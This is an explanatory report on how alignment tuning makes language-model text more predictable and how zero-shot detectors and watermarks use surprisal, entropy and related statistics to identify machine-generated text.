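# How alignment tuning changes the detectability of machine-generated text

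## What are alignment tuning, surprisal and detection?

Alignment tuning is the training that turns a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and gives answers people like. It tends to make the model's writing more predictable and more uniform. Many detectors of machine-generated text measure predictability, so this makes tuned text easier for them to detect. Some researchers now want to restore variety to tuned models, but more varied text might be harder to detect when someone misuses it. Judging that risk requires some probability theory and an understanding of what a detector's accuracy figures mean.

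### Next-token probabilities

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large text collections to predict the next token, which Türkoğlu (2026) defines in *Large Language Models* as a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

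Anthropic's post *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the opening "The weather today was cold and…" as an example. "Grey" and "overcast" are likely next words, and "sugary" is very unlikely. A random number determines which of the likely words appears, so the same prompt can produce different text on each run.

The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025, *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*). A product of hundreds of small numbers is unwieldy, but taking logarithms turns it into a sum. The negative of each term in that sum is the token's surprisal.

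### Surprisal, perplexity and entropy

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Suppose a model scored the sentence "The weather today was cold and grey." like this:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
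| --- | --- | --- |
| The | 1/8 | 3 |
| weather | 1/64 | 6 |
| today | 1/16 | 4 |
| was | 1/2 | 1 |
| cold | 1/16 | 4 |
| and | 1/4 | 2 |
| grey | 1/8 | 3 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is 24 bits over eight tokens, an average of 3. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, here 2³ = 8, which means the model's uncertainty was on average that of a choice among eight equally likely tokens. If "sugary" replaces "grey" and has a probability of 1/8,192, or 13 bits, the average rises to 4.25 bits and the perplexity to about 19. A single word like this could not double the perplexity of a text of several hundred words, which is one reason detectors do better on long texts.

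Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability across the possible next tokens, before one is chosen. It is the average surprisal of those tokens, weighted by their probabilities. An even choice among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits, while a 90/10 split between two tokens has about 0.47 bits. In another of Anthropic's examples, "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right continuation is "Mathematica", and the entropy is close to zero.

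If software samples tokens directly from a model's probabilities, the text's surprisal under that model averages out to the entropy. Human writers do not sample from those probabilities. Dubois and colleagues note that the best detectors that need no training data rely on the assumption that human text is more surprising than machine text.

Surprisal depends on both the text and the model used to compute it. A detector computes it with a scoring model, which is often not the model that wrote the text. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* that the source model is usually unknown in practice, so the detector has to use a substitute and loses some performance. The prompt is usually unavailable too, so a phrase that the prompt made almost inevitable can have high surprisal under a scoring model given only the answer.

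### From base model to tuned model

Pretraining on large text collections produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, since both occur in the text it learned from. In this report, alignment tuning means everything developers do next to make the model follow instructions and produce preferred answers, and the result is a tuned model. *WildTrace* (2026) lists the usual methods as supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

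In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with example answers. It still learns to predict the next token, but now from text that shows how an assistant should respond.

Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

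Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaces the human judgement with a program. Typical checks are whether code passes its unit tests and whether a mathematical answer exactly matches the known one (*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model*, 2025). According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this has become the preferred method for teaching models to reason, and developers have extended it to tasks that are harder to check, where an imperfect automatic grader scores answers against a rubric.

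Not every tuned model goes through all of these stages. Türkoğlu describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model that skipped supervised fine-tuning and learned only from rule-based checks of accuracy and format. A finding about RLHF may therefore not apply to a model that learned mostly from such checks.

Tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour with little computation. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made RLHF well known, Türkoğlu gives 4.9 units of computation for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, together under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain the underlying GPT-3. Yet people rating the answers preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts) to an untuned one with 175 billion. These figures date from 2022, before developers began long training runs with checkable rewards.

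To learn how tuning affects detectability, researchers need to compare the same model before and after tuning. Comparing a tuned model from one company with a base model from another would mix the effects of tuning with those of model size and training data. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, Xu and Zubiaga (2025) ran detectors on the output of Meta's Llama-7B as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after RLHF. Many developers of open models release both a base and a tuned version, so researchers can make such comparisons without training a new model.

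### Sampling settings

Software often reshapes the model's probabilities before it draws a token. The rules for doing so are the sampling settings, and four of them come up repeatedly in work on detection:

- Temperature, written T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5 a 90/10 split becomes roughly 99/1, and at T = 2 it becomes 75/25. T = 1 changes nothing, and as T approaches zero the software always takes the most probable token.
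- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens and discards the rest.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- A repetition penalty, which *CTRL* (2019) introduced, makes tokens that have already appeared in the text less probable.

None of these alters the model's weights, so the same tuned model can produce text with quite different surprisal depending on settings that a reader never sees.

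### Provenance tools

A provenance tool is any means of establishing where a text came from. Detectors are provenance tools that need only the text itself. A trained detector is a classifier that has learned from labelled human and machine texts. A zero-shot detector computes a statistic from a language model's probabilities and needs no training beyond, in some cases, setting a threshold (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024, *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*). Other tools need help from whoever runs the model. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, call the two kinds passive and active. A provider can search its logs of past output for a match. It can put a watermark into the text, a statistical pattern that a holder of the key can test for. It can also attach signed metadata, as Anthropic does for image files, but the metadata is lost when someone pastes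 a passage into an email. European law has required marking since August 2, 2026, with a grace period until December 2 for systems already on the market, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* helps companies comply. Google's Gemini has carried a text watermark since 2024, and *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that every Claude model released after August 2, 2026 carries one.

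### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each text a score, and whoever uses it picks a threshold above which a text counts as machine-generated. The detection rate is the share of machine texts that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Measuring false positives requires texts known to be written by humans. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, rarely labeled these essays "AI". GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" label and accepted its less confident verdicts. The rate also depends on the writers. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, recounts a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues,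 in which seven detectors flagged on average 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The essays that all seven flagged had markedly low perplexity. Those detectors are old now, but the results show how a tool that measures predictability can mistake predictable human writing for machine-generated text.

When machine-generated texts are rare, even a small false positive rate can mean that most flagged texts are human-written. Schnell imagines 10,000 essays, of which 100 are machine-generated, and a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. It flags 95 machine essays and 495 human ones, so a flagged essay has only about a 16% chance of being machine-generated. With a 1% false positive rate and the same detection rate, it would flag only 99 human essays, and the chance would rise to about 49%. Researchers therefore customarily report the detection rate at a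 false positive rate fixed at 1%.

Many papers instead lead with AUROC, the chance that a random machine text scores above a random human text. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC also equals the average detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) objects that this gives equal weight to rates far too high for real use. False positive rates from 0 to 1% make up only a hundredth of that range, so a detector that caught no machine text at those rates could still have an AUROC of almost 0.99.

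In a hypothetical test, a detector scores 100 human texts and 100 machine texts. Five of the human texts are boilerplate so predictable that they score above every machine text, and the other 95 score below every machine text. The AUROC is 0.95. But if only one human text may cross the threshold, the threshold must be higher than every machine text's score, and the detector catches none of them. If five human texts may cross, it can catch all 100 machine texts.

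Real detectors show milder versions of this. Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and LogRank are all zero-shot detectors:

| Detector | Texts to catch | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Direct model output | 0.990 | 91.2% | Perrone and Romano |
| Binoculars | Direct model output | 0.983 | 93.5% | Perrone and Romano |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Human text that a model rewrote | 0.874 | 30.8% | Perrone and Romano |
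| Binoculars | Model output, seven tasks | 0.849 | 58% | Tufts and colleagues |
| LogRank | Model output, seven tasks | 0.776 | 9% | Tufts and colleagues |

The detector with an AUROC of 0.874 still missed more than two thirds of the texts at the strict threshold. On the seven tasks, Binoculars and LogRank differ by only 0.07 in AUROC, but one catches about six times as many machine texts as the other at that threshold. On direct output, the detector with the higher AUROC catches fewer machine texts.

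The stricter measure is less precise because it depends on very few texts. Perrone and Romano computed each threshold from 600 human texts, so the six highest-scoring ones determined it. Their 95% interval for the 30.8% figure runs from 26.4% to 34.7%, compared with 0.868 to 0.879 for the matching AUROC. A gap of a few percentage points between two detection rates at a 1% false positive rate may therefore be noise, especially in studies with fewer human texts.

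## How does alignment tuning lower surprisal?

Preference training makes high-scoring answers more probable and others less probable, so probability that the base model spread over many answers becomes concentrated on a few. This concentration accounts for much of the fall in surprisal. Whether the text is also predictable to another scoring model depends on which answers became more probable.

### The objective and its solution

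Reinforcement learning from human feedback searches for the model that maximises

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the base model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far tuning has moved the model. For each text the tuned model might write, take the logarithm of its tuned probability divided by its base probability, then average over texts, weighting each by its tuned probability. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly. The number β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution:

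tuned probability = base probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. DPO is designed to reach the same solution. Both methods usually start from the model after supervised fine-tuning, so "base probability" here means the probability before preference training.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that without the KL term, the best solution puts all probability on the highest-scoring text, or on the few that tie for first place. This would happen even with a perfect reward, because any probability on a lower-scoring text lowers the average reward.

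The KL term limits this narrowing, but perhaps not by much. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels Z and leaves the odds between them, which are the base model's odds times exp(difference in reward / β). *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) draws two consequences. First, when β is small, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. At β = 0.1, scoring one point higher multiplies an answer's odds against another by e¹⁰, about 22,000. Second, if two answers score the same, their odds stay the same as in the base model, whatever β is, so a correct solution that was fifty times rarer than another stays fifty times rarer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the narrowing to reward maximisation itself, which the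 KL term only opposes.

### A three-token example

Suppose an answer is a single token, A, B or C, with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let β be 0.5. A reward of 1 multiplies a token's weight by e², about 7.39, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. If A gets the reward, the weights become 3.69, 0.3 and 0.2, and dividing by their total gives 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. The last column shows the result if C gets the reward instead.

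| | Base model | Reward on A | Reward on C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of A | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Probability of B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Probability of C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.49 | 0.64 | 1.27 |
| KL divergence from the base model (bits) | 0 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Average surprisal under the base model (bits) | 1.49 | 1.12 | 1.95 |

Entropy falls in both cases. But when tuning rewards C, the text's average surprisal under the base model rises from 1.49 to 1.95 bits, because the tuned model now mostly writes a token to which the base model assigned a low probability. In the last three rows, average surprisal under the base model equals the tuned model's entropy plus the KL divergence (up to rounding). So tuning makes text more predictable to the base model only if entropy falls by more than KL divergence rises.

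Surprisal distinguishes tuned text from base-model text more consistently when a tuned model does the scoring. Tokens drawn from the base model average about 2.1 bits of surprisal under either tuned model, while the tuned models' own tokens average 0.64 and 1.27 bits. If human writing resembles base-model text, it should also have higher surprisal than tuned text under either tuned model. When the base model does the scoring, tuned text can have higher or lower surprisal than base-model text, depending on which token was rewarded.

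Entropy doesn't have to fall either. With the reward on C and β raised to 1, the probabilities become 0.37, 0.22 and 0.40, and entropy rises slightly, to 1.54 bits. A mild reward for an unlikely option evens out the distribution. The formula alone therefore can't explain why tuned models are so consistently narrow, because its effect also depends on what raters reward.

### Raters prefer familiar wording

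Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters reward text partly for being typical. They cite psychological research in which people like what is familiar and easy to process, and they write the reward as

reward = true usefulness + α × log(base probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the solution above gives

tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness / β)

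Any positive α makes the exponent greater than one. Among equally useful answers, the second factor is constant, so the effect is the same as lowering the temperature, but applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. In the three-token example, if α equals β and all tokens are equally useful, the probabilities become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Entropy drops to 1.23 bits, and average surprisal under the base model drops to 1.31 bits. Unlike a reward on C, this kind of reward makes text more predictable to the base model too.

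To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The answer with the higher average log-probability per token under a base model tended to be rated more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in log-probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above. These values of α can't be used directly in the exponent, because the fit used log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

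On four other preference datasets, one labelled by GPT-4 instead of people, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and base model. This weak tendency is harder to interpret, because these pairs were not matched for correctness and better answers may simply be more probable.

Matching answers on correctness still leaves some doubt, since a correct answer can be clumsy or incoherent. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had this problem when they tried to build pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Reading eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable story in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. The sample is tiny and the researchers were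 the raters, but some of the apparent preference for typical text could be a reasonable dislike of incoherent stories.

Developers also use models as raters, which could make the bias worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign of this. They had two families of 7-billion-parameter models judge pairs of stories at each stage of tuning. When they asked which story was better, no tuned judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one was as much as one percentage point above its base model's. With only ten prompts, however, they could not rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

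### Three different quantities

Claims that tuning "reduces diversity" can refer to any of three quantities, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

| Quantity | What researchers compare |
| --- | --- |
| Entropy per token | The next-token probabilities at each position |
| Output diversity | Several whole answers to the same prompt |
| Distance from human text | Model text and human text |

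Entropy per token, diversity of meaning and similarity to human writing are different properties. A model that picks its first word evenly from sixteen options, then gives a fixed 200-token answer for each, has only 4 bits of entropy in total, or 0.02 per token, yet two of its answers will differ 15 times out of 16. Another model might choose evenly between two synonyms at every position but always make the same point, which gives it one bit of entropy per token and no diversity of meaning. A third model that answered tax questions with endlessly varied sonnets would score high on both measures, but its output would be very unlike what people write.

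### Entropy per token

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured entropy in matched base and tuned models, mainly from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They report it as a branching factor, which is 2 raised to the average entropy per token in bits, or roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. For each prompt, they drew 50 outputs at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The tasks included exam questions, news writing and stories.

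Tuning lowered the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer the drop could reach tenfold, for example from 12 to 1.2 (about 3.6 to 0.3 bits per token). Alignment tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports a lower branching factor after tuning in all 12 of its model–task comparisons, which covered mathematics, coding, sentence completion and stories.

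The size of the gap depends a lot on the setting. Yang and colleagues also measured branching factors on science and mathematics exam questions at a temperature of 0.6. The results were nearly the same for the base Llama-3-70B (1.31) and its tuned version (1.28), because the low temperature had already removed most of the alternatives from both models.

The branching factor also usually fell as an answer got longer, in both base and tuned models. When the researchers replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. So long answers are predictable partly because the model conditions on its own text. Tuning lowers the starting branching factor and makes the early decline steeper.

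*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports another effect of context in one tuned model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model's median entropy per token was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Tuning had not made the model confident about text in general, only when it continues its own answers in the assistant role.

Much of alignment tuning may consist of choosing among ways of writing that the base model has already learned. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation with a method they call nudging. They let the base Llama-3-70B write answers, but whenever its most probable next token had a low probability, a much smaller tuned model supplied one word. Most of these interventions came early, and the base model's branching factor then fell quickly. A few assistant-like words, such as "Sure", seem to be enough to put a base model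 on a predictable path it already knew, though the experiment doesn't rule out other effects of tuning.

The stage of tuning that lowers the branching factor most varies between models. On story writing, Yang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor of OLMo-2 7B by 42.3%, while DPO cut it by 20.5%. In OLMo-2 13B, supervised fine-tuning cut it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. In a separate set of models, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or conventional reinforcement learning brought it to about 2.2. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected preferences on the model's newest answers kept the branching factor higher.

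Supervised fine-tuning has no reward or KL term, so the formula for preference training can't explain its share of the drop in surprisal. The model learns to imitate example answers, so if those answers are uniform, its output will be too.

### Diversity across answers

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) suspect that outputs become less diverse mainly because the tuning examples are uniform. They examined 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released the intermediate stages of tuning. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. For each prompt, they generated 16 answers, turned each into a sentence embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and averaged the distances between pairs.

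Olmo 3 has three lines of models. Think models are trained to reason step by step before answering, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
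| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost nearly everything at the first stage, where it was trained to imitate reasoning traces from only two other models. Instruct imitated answers from a broader set of sources and lost less at that stage, then more under DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training data affects the stage at which diversity disappears, even when the sequence of methods is the same. However, the two lines aren't independent experiments, because Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model. Its 38% loss is what remained after it recovered some variety.

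The RL-Zero result seems to conflict with the theory. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, which under Korbak and colleagues' analysis should produce the most extreme concentration. But a pass/fail check gives every correct answer the same reward, so the optimum allows any mixture of correct answers. Training also stops well short of the optimum. The RL-Zero models solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems on the first attempt, against 93% for Think, and some of the variety they kept came from mistakes.

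Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of different correct answers by measuring diversity among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, less than 10% of the lost diversity came from correct answers becoming less varied, and most of it came from wrong answers disappearing. Less varied correct answers accounted for 57% to 64% of the loss on the mathematics tasks and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions.

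The tuned models expressed much the same content in varied words, and their stories still improved by the usual standard. A model acting as judge preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, although their semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to about 0.20. Lexical diversity, measured as the number of distinct word sequences relative to the number expected by chance, rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for Think. It generally held steady or rose on the other tasks too, although the final reinforcement-learning stage lowered it on nearly all of them.

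This makes it hard to judge narrowing by counting repeated phrases. It also means that a loss of semantic diversity needn't make any single text more predictable word by word. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) draws a similar distinction. In Zephyr, another open model, entropy per token was 34% lower after DPO (0.776 nats instead of 1.175), so most of it remained even as answers to the same question grew more alike. The paper also cites a case where reinforcement learning with checkable rewards raised entropy per token but reduced the variety of final answers.

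The Olmo 3 figures cover only one model family at one size. They were also measured at a temperature of 0.6, below the 1.0 recommended for the base model, which probably makes the base model look less diverse than it would in normal use.

### Distance from human text

A base model learns to predict human text, so its own text should have about the same surprisal under the model as human text does. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports roughly this pattern in dialogue. Base models had similar perplexity on human replies and on their own, while tuned models had very low perplexity on their own replies and markedly higher perplexity on human ones, much like the tuned models in the three-token example.

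The gap also appears in creative writing. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compares human and model continuations across 22 combinations of model family and dataset. Instruction tuning significantly widened the surprisal gap between human and model text in 18 to 20 of them, depending on the measure. It also significantly lowered the surprisal of the model's own text in 18. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

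Tuned models also differ more from human writing than base models do on measures that don't use surprisal. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 matched the style of human English texts better than any other model tested. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) measured how often a reply reuses grammatical structures from the previous turn of a conversation. Base models were at or near the human level, and every tuned model was above it. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that when base and tuned models continued the same human-written openings, the tuned continuations shared fewer and shorter exact passages with a large collection of human text.

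*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models can be either less or more varied than the texts they are supposed to match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both mismatches. A tuned model that becomes more diverse could therefore approach the variety of human writing or exceed it.

### Predictable to which model?

Nik Khah and Bahreini used real stories to study the question raised by the three-token example. They had models from the OLMo-2 and Zephyr families write 20 stories for each of ten prompts at every stage of tuning, then computed surprisal in two ways, including the prompt both times.

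The first test measured surprisal with the base model of the *other* family, which had no connection with the model that wrote the story. Stories from the tuned Zephyr models had 24% to 25% lower surprisal per token than those from Zephyr's base model. For OLMo-2 the drop was 7% to 9%. In practice, then, tuning made stories more predictable to an unrelated base model, as in the case where A earns the reward. Nearly all of that drop came from supervised fine-tuning.

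They then took each story's surprisal under the fully tuned model in the writer's family and subtracted its surprisal under the family's base model. This difference is the negative logarithm of the tuned-to-base probability ratio, a quantity that Liu and colleagues use as a detector. Negative values mean that the tuned model predicts the story better.

| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2: surprisal under the other family's base model | OLMo-2: tuned minus base surprisal (nats per token) | Zephyr: surprisal under the other family's base model | Zephyr: tuned minus base surprisal (nats per token) |
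| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 1.915 nats | +0.434 | 2.105 nats | +0.243 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −9.2% | −0.121 | −24.9% | −0.139 |
| DPO | −7.0% | −0.567 | −24.0% | −0.325 |

DPO made the stories slightly less predictable to the unrelated base model and much more predictable to the tuned model relative to its base. This looks like partly the other case, in which training rewards something a base model would not have chosen. The OLMo-2 comparison between supervised fine-tuning and DPO is the most trustworthy, because neither of the two scoring models wrote those stories. Models predict their own output well, which exaggerates the difference at the ends of the scale.

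Much of what the tuned models learned to predict is shared between developers. When Nik Khah and Bahreini repeated the subtraction with the other family's tuned and base models, the results for individual stories correlated at 0.68 for OLMo-2 and 0.80 for Zephyr. But about two thirds of the change across stages was specific to the family for OLMo-2, and a little under half for Zephyr. A tuned scoring model from another developer would capture the common chatbot style but miss the changes specific to the family.

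## How do zero-shot detectors use low surprisal?

A zero-shot detector reduces a scoring model's probabilities to a single number for each text. The oldest detectors use average surprisal or something close to it. A text's subject and the prompt that produced it also affect surprisal, so later detectors try to correct for them. Some of the newest detectors look for signs of alignment tuning more directly, by comparing a tuned scoring model with its base model.

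### Average log-likelihood and log-rank

For a text of n tokens, the simplest statistic is

average log-likelihood = (1/n) × sum of log p(token | preceding tokens)

This is average surprisal with the sign reversed, so a high value suggests a machine.

Log-rank uses only the order of the probabilities. The most probable next token has rank 1, the second most probable has rank 2, and the detector averages the logarithms of the ranks. If ten continuations are almost equally likely, even the most probable one has a surprisal of about 3.3 bits, but its log-rank is zero. The logarithm keeps unlikely tokens from dominating the average. If one token in a 200-token text has rank 20,000 and all the others have rank 1, the average rank is about 101, while the average log-rank stays close to zero.

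*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared these statistics on text from five base models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. Each model continued the first 30 tokens of human texts and then served as the scoring model for its own output. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Statistic | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average log-likelihood | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
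| Average rank | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Average log-rank | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Average entropy | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| DetectGPT | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Average entropy ignores which token actually came next. It is nearly useless on its own, but it becomes important below as a correction.

Plain log-likelihood can fail badly on tuned text. In the three-token example with the reward on C, tuned text has higher surprisal under the base model than base-model text does. If base-model text stands in for human writing, a detector that scores with the base model will rate the tuned text as more likely to be human. Log-rank gives the same wrong ordering, with averages of 1.16 bits for tuned text and 0.62 bits for base-model text.

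A tuned scoring model correctly ranks machine text as less surprising than human text. Liu and colleagues also found that tuned scoring models did better than base models on DetectRL, a benchmark with text from four chat models, several subject areas and various attempts at disguise. They report the average of AUROC and F1, out of 100. (F1 combines the share of machine texts that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) Log-likelihood scored 66.4 with the base Llama-3.2-1B and 77.5 with the tuned version. With Gemma-2-2B, it scored 65.7 with the base version and 72.5 with the tuned one.

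### DetectGPT: comparison with altered versions

A passage about an obscure subject has high surprisal whoever wrote it. DetectGPT therefore compares each passage with slightly altered versions of itself:

score = log p(text) − average log p(altered versions)

DetectGPT makes each altered version by hiding about 15% of the words, in two-word spans, and having a second model, T5, fill the gaps. The scoring model then evaluates the original and about 100 altered versions. Mitchell and colleagues also divide the score by the standard deviation across the versions, which raises the AUROC by about 0.02.

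DetectGPT is based on the idea that a model's own text tends to lie near a local peak of the model's probability function, so almost any small change makes it less probable, whereas changes to human text can raise or lower its probability because it does not lie at such a peak. DetectGPT therefore compares a text's probability with the average probability of slightly changed versions. This comparison estimates curvature, because the second derivative of a curve at a point depends on how far the point lies above or below the average of its neighbours.

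The altered versions are about the same subject as the original, so the subject has little effect on the comparison. On news articles, DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.87 for log-rank. On Wikipedia text from the largest model, GPT-NeoX, its AUROC was only 0.79.

DetectGPT depends on a good rewriter. If T5 produces clumsy sentences, the probability of human text falls too, and the contrast with machine text shrinks. Detection became much worse when Mitchell and colleagues filled the gaps with random tokens, and it improved with larger versions of T5. DetectGPT is also slow, because changing one word alters the context of every later word, so the scoring model has to process each altered version from the beginning.

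### Fast-DetectGPT: comparison with the expected alternatives

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed the rewriting. At each position, the scoring model already assigns a probability to every token that could have come next. Their detector keeps the preceding text fixed and compares the actual token with these alternatives:

score = (log p(text) − expected log p) ÷ standard deviation

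When one model supplies both the scores and the alternatives, each token adds its position's entropy minus its own surprisal to the numerator. At a position with a 90/10 split between two tokens, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The likely token has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and contributes +0.32, while the unlikely token has a surprisal of 3.32 bits and contributes −2.85. At a position with eight equally likely tokens, every choice contributes zero because it gives no evidence about the writer.

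Fast-DetectGPT reached an average AUROC of 0.989 on text from the same five base models, compared with 0.955 for DetectGPT. It scored the news texts in 233 seconds, while DetectGPT took about 22 hours. Using small open models for scoring, it detected 87% of the stories written by ChatGPT at a 1% false positive rate.

Average entropy helps separate human text from ChatGPT text, but not from base-model text. In Bao and colleagues' tests, it had an AUROC of 0.50 on text from the five base models and 0.27 on text from ChatGPT. The tests treated high entropy as a sign of machine text, so 0.27 means that the ChatGPT text had *lower* entropy than the human text in about 73% of pairs. ChatGPT's wording apparently tended to leave the scoring model with fairly few likely choices for the next word.

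Machine text can also score zero, so a score of zero does not mean "human". Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show in *AdaDetectGPT* that when a text is an exact sample from the scoring model, and the alternatives come from that model too, the score approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 as the text gets longer. In the 90/10 example, the average is zero because 0.9 × 0.32 and 0.1 × 2.85 cancel. Yet Bao and colleagues report scores of around 3 for machine text and close to 0 for human text. A positive average is only possible if the text favours likely tokens more than exact sampling would, or if the alternatives come from another model. Machine text scores higher in either case, but a threshold that works in one setup may fail in another.

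The result also means that low entropy by itself does not help Fast-DetectGPT. Exact samples from a tuned model and from a base model both average zero when scored by the model that produced them. Tuning can, however, change the score of human text. In the three-token example, when the tuned model does the scoring, tuned text averages 0 and base text averages −0.83 bits per token. When the base model does the scoring, base text averages 0 and tuned text averages −0.47, so Fast-DetectGPT wrongly ranks tuned text below base text, as plain likelihood does.

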